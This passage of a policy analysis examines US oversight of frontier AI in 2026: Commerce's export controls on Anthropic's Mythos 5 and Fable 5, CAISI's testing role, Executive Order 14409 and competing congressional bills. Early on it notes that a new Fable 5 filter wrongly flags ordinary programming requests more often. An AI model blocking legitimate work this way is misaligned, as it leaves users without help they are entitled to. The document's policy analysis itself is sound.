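Lutnick loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, which he could change at any time, and give its own foreign staff access, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 went back to a limited group of partners, as before the ban, according to CIO Dive.

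In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick said he could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. In less than three weeks, Commerce had obtained from one developer something like a reporting duty and a say in later releases, though no statute gives it either one.

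Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5. The company says the filter blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but wrongly flags ordinary programming requests more often. The ban therefore led to a repair, although it is debatable whether so small a flaw needed one.

### Why a power over exports stopped sales to Americans

If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An AI company with millions of customers usually does not know their nationality, so if the law forbids it to serve any foreigner, its only safe course is to serve nobody.

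Americans lost access to Fable 5 for that practical reason, since Commerce had claimed no power over sales to them. A developer that checked every customer's citizenship could comply with the same letter and keep selling to Americans. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have a reason to build such a check, and export controls will become less useful for stopping a release in the United States as more of them do.

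Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. These "is informed" letters take effect without a public rule. Commerce has often used similar letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person worldwide, although the regulation concerns military-intelligence users linked to certain countries, such as China and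 Russia.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer while the weights stay on the company's computers. BIS said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

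Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code that programmers write, but the rules do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own models on a huge number of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

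Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. An answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. But this would justify blocking only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

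An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Such cases are also hard to win, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. The letter seems to have had a strong legal basis for covering the weights but a weak one for covering ordinary customers, the people it affected most.

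### What CAISI tested and how far it mattered

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House budget hearing in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If his account is right, Commerce divided the work much as Congress had planned for fasteners, with NIST doing the technical work and BIS handling enforcement.

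Reporting on the decision does not fit Kessler's account very well. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its tests had little influence. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, did hear about the model's abilities in a briefing, and he met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following Monday, when the models were already offline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

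CAISI had a clearer role in the models' return. CyberScoop reported that CAISI had stress-tested the new safeguards. The weakness of the old safeguards was the reason for the ban, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both sets and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic had an incentive to make it sound favourable. CAISI was under orders not to publish its assessments, so outsiders could not compare them with Anthropic's summary. A tester might also think safeguards are strong overall and still want one weakness fixed. CAISI's tests probably helped Lutnick justify lifting the ban, but there is no public evidence that they led to it.

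On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the letter and which bodies had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the ban. A regulator applying a published standard would have had most of this information before acting.

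### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmarks

Trump signed his order on advanced AI security ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order relied on voluntary access and classified tests. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They had 60 days to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

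The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The three agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director, among others, about the work as a whole. The order does not list either of them for decisions on individual models, and it does not mention CAISI.

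A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on would be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The public release could come later than the partners' access.

Keeping the benchmarks secret stops attackers from seeing them and developers from training on them. But the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer may have to accept a result it cannot examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on its mistakes. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration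 may have given the secret work to another agency partly because NIST usually publishes its drafts and asks for comments.

Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, although the rest of the framework is voluntary. Its claim holds only for models already on sale, because the executive order gives the NSA no right to access unreleased ones.

The order's statement that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance did not prevent the letter to Anthropic. The statement applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Commerce claimed to be using such authority, so it could demand a licence from Anthropic without breaching the order's wording, although the letter seemed at odds with a promise of voluntary cooperation.

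The Congressional Research Service noted that developers might decline to take part in the framework, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. It covers only hacking, so the suspected biological-weapons flaw in the earlier example would not by itself bring a model under it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August and began talks on what to do next. The government has kept the contents secret, so CAISI's part in the final version is not publicly known. Transformer had reported earlier that CAISI would have a "crucial" role. That is plausible, since CAISI has agreements with the main developers and employs people who know how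 to test their models. But the order guarantees only that NIST will be consulted, and it leaves the key decision to the NSA.

### The three measures and the five powers

The table shows which supervisory powers the government claimed under each measure.

| Power | Reporting rule, 2024 (never final) | Export controls, June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | BIS: quarterly reports and answers to questions | BIS: records about exports | None; developers may volunteer it |
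| Inspect or test | The Act allows inspections, but the rule did not provide for them | None over models; CAISI tested by agreement | NSA and others test models they can get |
| Set binding rules | BIS, on reporting only | Secretary: licence terms for one company | None |
| Stop or recall a product | None | Secretary, for foreign users | None |
| Penalise | Fines or prison for refusing to report | Fines or prison for exporting without a licence | None |

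Neither NIST nor CAISI held any of the compulsory powers. The reporting rule would have applied to every company above a threshold but could not have stopped a release. The export controls did stop one, but Commerce applied them to a single company, without a published standard. The executive order sets a secret threshold, which is a standard of sorts, but provides no means of enforcing it.

The export controls put some pressure on developers to follow the executive order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the order's path. On the day Lutnick first loosened the controls on Anthropic, another developer, evidently OpenAI, said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. No one has reported that OpenAI had received such a letter. After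 seeing a competitor lose its best product in one evening, a developer may find it hard to treat the government's next request as optional.

### Whether Commerce already has a supervisor

This experience might suggest that the Commerce Department already has the supervisory powers CAISI lacks, and that the two offices need only work together. BIS has investigators, penalties and $122 million for enforcement, about twelve times CAISI's appropriation. Its letter took effect in an afternoon, while NIST took almost six years to write the fastener rules. CAISI could test a model and report a danger, and BIS could act without new legislation.

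The objection is that Congress wrote these laws to supply the armed forces and to keep technology from foreign rivals. The purpose of each law limits what BIS can do with it. Export controls deal with foreign users, so a licence requirement for foreigners would not stop an American citizen from using a model to attack an American hospital. The export rules also generally exempt software that its maker has already published, and no letter can recall a model's weights after a developer has released them for anyone to download.

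In one respect, a biological flaw might fit export law better than Fable's hacking flaw did. Just Security notes that Commerce regularly sends "is informed" letters about activities that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The government would still have to show that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export.

Export law also gives a developer little idea of what it must do to protect itself. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 and had reportedly received approval, but it still lost the model three days after launch. A developer that expects the same treatment may decide that early testing only gives officials more material to use against it. This could harm cooperation more than an ordinary regulator would, because passing an ordinary regulator's test normally gives a developer some protection.

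Mayer Brown suggests that once the government knows which technical features concern it, BIS could list them in a temporary category of its export rules. Every developer would then know the threshold. That would address a complaint from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, that the administration was making policy through private letters. Kessler showed little interest in this and said he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". A published threshold would make the controls fairer, but they would still apply only to exports.

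The arrangement also depends heavily on the people in charge. A new president ended the reporting duty on his first day. Secretary Lutnick imposed the export controls and withdrew them within three weeks, and the government's own testers seem to have had little to do with the decision to impose them. In the battery additive dispute, a secretary sided with a company against the Bureau's scientists. Lutnick acted against a company, but politics mattered more than the test results in both cases.

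Anthropic opposed the letter but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Rozenshtein thought the letter's legal basis was at least plausible, but also concluded that Congress would have to write standards and a procedure if the government meant to switch models on and off. The export controls are better evidence for that view than for the idea that Commerce already has an AI supervisor. The department can interrupt a release when it sees a foreign threat, and it could probably revive compulsory reporting, but it has no general authority to decide whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

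The official with three weeks before a release still has the best chance of delaying it through BIS. If CAISI confirms the flaw, the official can take the results to the Secretary, who could sign a letter the same day. The Secretary would have to describe the danger as a risk that foreigners will obtain the model, regardless of who is most likely to misuse it. If the developer can check its customers' citizenship, it can still release the model to Americans on schedule.

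## Proposals to keep CAISI in NIST, move it, or give the powers to another agency

Several bills in the Congress that ends in early January 2027 would settle who, if anyone, can impose requirements on AI developers. One would keep CAISI in NIST without giving it that power. Others would give the power to a new office in the Commerce Department, to the NSA, to the Energy Department or to a new agency. None had become law by the end of November 2026. Bills that have not passed when the Congress ends will lapse, but sponsors often reintroduce them.

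### H.R. 9363: a place in the statute but no power

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and leave it in NIST. The House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026 (*Full Committee Markup*). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. CAISI would continue to sign voluntary agreements, test models and support voluntary standards.

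Subsection (g) provides that the new section "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". CAISI would have no such authority even without that sentence, which mainly stops lawyers from reading a power into the bill's vaguer duties, such as the duty to "seek to reduce any risk of misuse" of AI systems. Congress could still give the director such authority in another statute. An earlier House Science Committee text, dated 16 June, included a broader statement that the section gave no regulatory authority to any federal, state, local or tribal agency. The substitute, dated 22 June, dropped that statement.

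The bill's no-regulatory-use clause would probably change more. The 2014 clause protects only what companies tell NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure, while the bill's would cover anything a developer gives CAISI's director under the bill. No government in the United States could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. CAISI could publish it only with the developer's consent, and nobody could get it through a Freedom of Information request. NIST's announcements of its testing agreements do not mention any such firm promise to developers.

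That promise could keep the Secretary of Commerce from restricting the model with the suspected biological weapons flaw. Suppose the developer hands over the model, CAISI confirms the flaw, and the Secretary wants BIS to act. Although CAISI made the measurement itself, the developer's lawyers would argue that the result is protected information because it depended on the model the developer supplied. If a court agreed, CAISI could warn the Secretary, but the Secretary could not use the warning to restrict the model.

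The 16 June text also included a sentence preserving existing reporting duties, as the 2014 clause does, but the substitute omits it. A developer might claim that a state regulator could not use facts about an incident if the developer had reported them to CAISI first. A court would probably reject this claim, because a regulator that gets its own report from the company is not using CAISI's copy. Congress could remove the doubt by restoring the sentence.

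The whole section would expire five years after enactment. A sunset makes some sense for a subject that changes so quickly, because it forces Congress to revisit the law. But the promises of confidentiality would expire too, and the bill does not specify what would then protect the information CAISI already held. That uncertainty could matter to a developer deciding in the fourth year whether to share an unreleased model.

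The bill also lets the Secretary study whether CAISI should move to another agency of the Commerce Department or become an agency of the department in its own right. The study, which is optional (the Secretary "may" conduct it), would also recommend any new authority CAISI should have. The bill does not mention moving CAISI outside Commerce, although Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

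CAISI would get more influence and some money instead of power. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have helped in June 2026, when CAISI had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. But the director would not have to publish evaluations, so an administration could halt publication again.

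The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026, and up to 15 expert hires at salaries as high as the vice president's. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call. He withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed the cap on expert hires.

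### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Earlier in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have made CAISI close to a regulator. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license outside auditors called "independent verification organizations". Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one and open its records to it. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, then report to CAISI. Developers would also have to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

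CAISI could not have stopped a release under this draft, and developers would not have had to follow their auditors' recommendations, as Transformer pointed out. Federal and state attorneys general would have sought fines of up to $1 million a day in court. CAISI's job would have been much like NIST's under the fastener law, when NIST accredited the laboratories that were to test bolts.

The draft would probably have moved CAISI out of NIST, though news accounts differ and the wording of the sponsors' summary does not settle it. Transformer reported that CAISI would leave NIST but stay in Commerce, while Cybersecurity Dive described the draft as codifying NIST's center. The summary places CAISI "within the Department of Commerce", but so is every office in NIST. However, the summary names NIST separately when it gives NIST a task, such as making a template for documenting AI models, and it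 has the Secretary appoint CAISI's director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traced these provisions to an older bipartisan bill that also had the Secretary choose the director. H.R. 9363, by contrast, expressly puts the center in NIST.

The question soon mattered less. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page draft was split up by subject because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

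CAISI loses its new role in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license auditors and does not mention CAISI or NIST. This may be partly because the House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees business regulation but not NIST.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a developer's safety framework must contain and on who can qualify as an auditor. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents within 72 hours. The heaviest duties would fall on companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. They would have to retain a licensed auditor, who would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order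 an extra audit at any time.

The drafters seem to have learned from cases like the fastener law, under which compulsory testing was due to start before there were enough laboratories. The largest companies would have to hire an auditor starting one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. But a single auditor would start that one-year period for all of these companies. Auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test measures that, and NIST has usually left such judgements to others.

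### How the FRONTIER Act would delay a release

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This includes a foreseeable danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident by helping someone make a biological weapon.

If CAISI told the Secretary about the flaw two weeks before the release, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the flaw first, but could issue the order immediately if the danger left no time for that. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence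 supported the order.

Keeping the model off the market for longer would require a written finding and a final order. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington. Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

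This procedure would answer some of the main complaints about the export-control letter, because Anthropic got neither a published standard nor a hearing before it lost Fable 5. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the procedure would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing might still cite a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign army would get the model.

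CAISI's role would depend on the Secretary. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment would have to apply them before any finding, and CAISI would be the obvious office to do that work. But the Secretary could assign the work to someone else or publish no methods. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, and also appoints the Under Secretary, so the Secretary would effectively control both the expert opinion and the decision.

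The FRONTIER Act could also conflict with H.R. 9363, although Obernolte sponsored both. If Congress passed both bills as written, the no-regulatory-use clause might prevent the Secretary from basing an emergency order on what a developer had voluntarily shown CAISI.

### Rules from Commerce, tests by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write rules for powerful models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would test the models before release. MeriTalk does not specify which part of Commerce would write the rules, so it could be NIST, BIS or a new office.

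The NSA already has the lead role under Executive Order 14409, but that framework is voluntary for developers and covers only hacking. The bill would require developers to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

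This would be the strongest of the proposals for the official with three weeks. A developer that had just submitted its model would have to wait for the review, and would have to repair the flaw if the NSA told it to. But the developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would also have to review substantial modifications of existing models, and if it had too few testers, developers could release dangerous models before it finished reviewing them.

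Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason not to rely only on the FRONTIER Act's private auditors, who might not be able to see the secret questions needed to test weapons knowledge properly. It counts less against CAISI, which already supports classified testing and draws on specialists from other agencies. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but would probably need similar help with biology.

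### The Energy Department or a new agency

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide material such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would owe a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not clearly require a model to pass the tests, but the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year.

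The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has cleared scientists, secure buildings and some of the world's fastest computers. Transformer also cited the department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies as an advantage. The agreement could also be a drawback, because the department would be testing its own partners' products.

Other proposals would give powers over AI developers to a new agency or to another existing department. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal themselves had suggested an independent body to license AI developers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The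 New Congress* (2026). The pause would presumably give companies a reason to want the agency set up quickly. Representative Ted Lieu plans a narrower measure that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems when they cause certain catastrophes.

### Plans for the Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so an AI law would need either President Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

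Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law, whereas the July text would stop states from adding any new duties on the same subjects. She would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. None of the reported changes would move the powers out of the Commerce Department.

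Senate proposals could still give NIST a role. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a SAFE AI Act under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring does not say in its summary whether the testing would be mandatory for developers. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington has published a framework that would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, such as losing control of an AI agent or the failure of a critical safeguard. The firm's summary does not name the agency that would receive the reports. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST, and will presumably chair it, so her choice of agency could matter a good deal.

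A House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require similar reports to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Members of Congress may also choose which agency gets the powers partly to keep AI within their own committees' jurisdiction. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

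The table compares the five most detailed proposals on four of the five supervisory powers. It leaves out the fifth, penalties, which courts would mostly impose.

| Proposal | Demand information | Inspect or test | Set binding rules | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | None | CAISI, by agreement | None | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | Auditors licensed by CAISI | CAISI, for auditors | None on safety grounds |
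| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Auditors licensed by the Under Secretary | Under Secretary | Secretary of Commerce |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA | Commerce Department | NSA, in effect |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | Left to a later plan | Only if the developer does not take part |

### Promoting and regulating in one department

According to Transformer, the lawmakers who considered other departments worried about Commerce's main mission, which is to "create the conditions for economic growth". An official with that mission might hesitate to hold back a profitable product. Congress has dealt with this problem before in nuclear power.

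The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) two jobs: helping a civilian nuclear industry grow and licensing its reactors. This was reasonable at first because nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission or its contractors. From 1961 the regulatory staff had their own director, but the same commissioners oversaw both jobs.

In the mid-1960s the AEC updated a 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident might do. The new estimates were much worse, partly because reactors had become larger, and the commission did not release the work until 1973. Around the end of 1970, researchers in Idaho tested a small model of the system that floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. Most of the water escaped without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim rules for these systems in 1971, and at public hearings the next year some experts from its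 own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were good enough.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new independent agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to another new agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would therefore put AI testing in the department that inherited the AEC's promotional side. The Energy Department may still be a good choice because of its scientists and laboratories, but it is an odd choice for anyone whose main objection to Commerce is the conflict of interest.

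The split removed a source of pressure on the regulators, but it took years and a serious accident to change how they worked. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a commission appointed by President Carter found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. In later decades, the industry complained that the NRC was too slow and demanding.

Commerce differs somewhat from the AEC, which was set up to develop the technology it regulated. Commerce promotes business in general, and it has a separate bureau, BIS, that has restricted American exporters for decades. The department's recent record can support either side. It took Anthropic's models off the market in an afternoon, but it had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues also cite a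 *New York Times* report about a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce agents worked on the case for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department then took it over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The administration decided to sell to China, and another cabinet department would have answered to the same president. An independent commission might have resisted for longer, but commissioners' protection from dismissal has weakened. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the NRC and three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the Supreme Court let the three dismissals at the safety commission take effect while the case continued. Commerce's promotional mission is a real reason to put a supervisor outside the department, but the move would probably protect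 it less than it would have in 1974.

### Testing and regulating in one agency

Another worry is that an agency with binding powers would lose its reputation for neutral measurement. NHTSA, the car-safety agency, is the best evidence against this. Congress gave its powers to the Secretary of Commerce in 1966 and moved them to the new Department of Transportation the following year.

Car manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards and can sell them without prior approval from NHTSA, which later has some cars tested. If the agency finds a violation or a dangerous defect, it can order a recall, though manufacturers begin most recalls themselves. Since the late 1970s NHTSA has also crash-tested new cars to inform buyers, and it now publishes the results as ratings of one to five stars. A car with a poor rating is still legal. For many years NHTSA ran the frontal crash test for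 its ratings at 35 miles an hour, five faster than the test in the binding standard.

NHTSA's record suggests that an agency can test products and punish their makers without ruining the tests. It has run a measurement programme somewhat like CAISI's alongside a regulatory one for more than 40 years. Carmakers advertise their good ratings, which they probably wouldn't do if buyers thought the tests were unfair.

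NHTSA, however, has two advantages that CAISI lacks. It can get cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot cut off its supply, and experts broadly agree on how to crash-test a car. NHTSA also finds most problems after people are already driving the cars. That approach would work poorly for AI developers that publish their weights.

Having all the powers in one place did not ensure that NHTSA used them, either. In 2007 and 2010, it considered investigating the General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches, but decided against it both times. The company did not recall the cars until 2014.

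### Access, expertise and the cost of a move

Developers might share less with CAISI if it could punish them, but this would matter less if the law also required them to provide their models. The American AI Security Act would require even developers that resented the NSA to hand over their models. The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors to a company's records, systems and staff, and require the auditors to describe in their reports any material limits on their access, so a developer could not secretly obstruct them.

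Some of the cooperation CAISI now gets voluntarily would still be hard to require by law. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, after CAISI had learned how the product was built. A law can require a developer to hand over documents and a working model, but it is much harder to make engineers raise concerns nobody has asked about. A developer under compulsion could also answer every request through its lawyers and only at the deadline.

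Congress could keep CAISI voluntary and give the binding powers to another agency, which is roughly what H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act would do together. It would then have to decide what CAISI may tell the regulator. Developers will treat CAISI as part of the regulator if it can pass everything on, but if it can pass nothing on, the regulator will have to repeat the tests with a second team, and people who can do this work are scarce and expensive. As a compromise, Congress could let CAISI report only evidence of an imminent danger to life. Developers might accept that more readily than full sharing, since embarrassing results that showed no such danger would stay private.

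Moving CAISI's office equipment would cost little. The larger risk is losing staff, because the office is small enough for a few resignations to do real damage, and it has already had a year of changing directors. CAISI would also lose some of its daily contact with NIST's laboratories and need a new legal basis for its testing.

The AEC was easier to divide than CAISI would be because its regulatory staff had worked under their own director for more than a decade before the split. The 1974 act also called for both sides to have enough technical resources. The NRC got its own research office but still paid the national laboratories to do much of the work. CAISI has no separate regulatory staff to move. If Congress split its testers between NIST and a new regulator, each agency might have too few people to test a major model in the weeks before its release.

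In 1972, Congress moved the regulation of fabrics to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission and told it to pay to use the laboratories of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. An AI regulator could pay CAISI for tests in the same way. Developers would then want to know whether each CAISI request for a model was for CAISI's own work or for the regulator.
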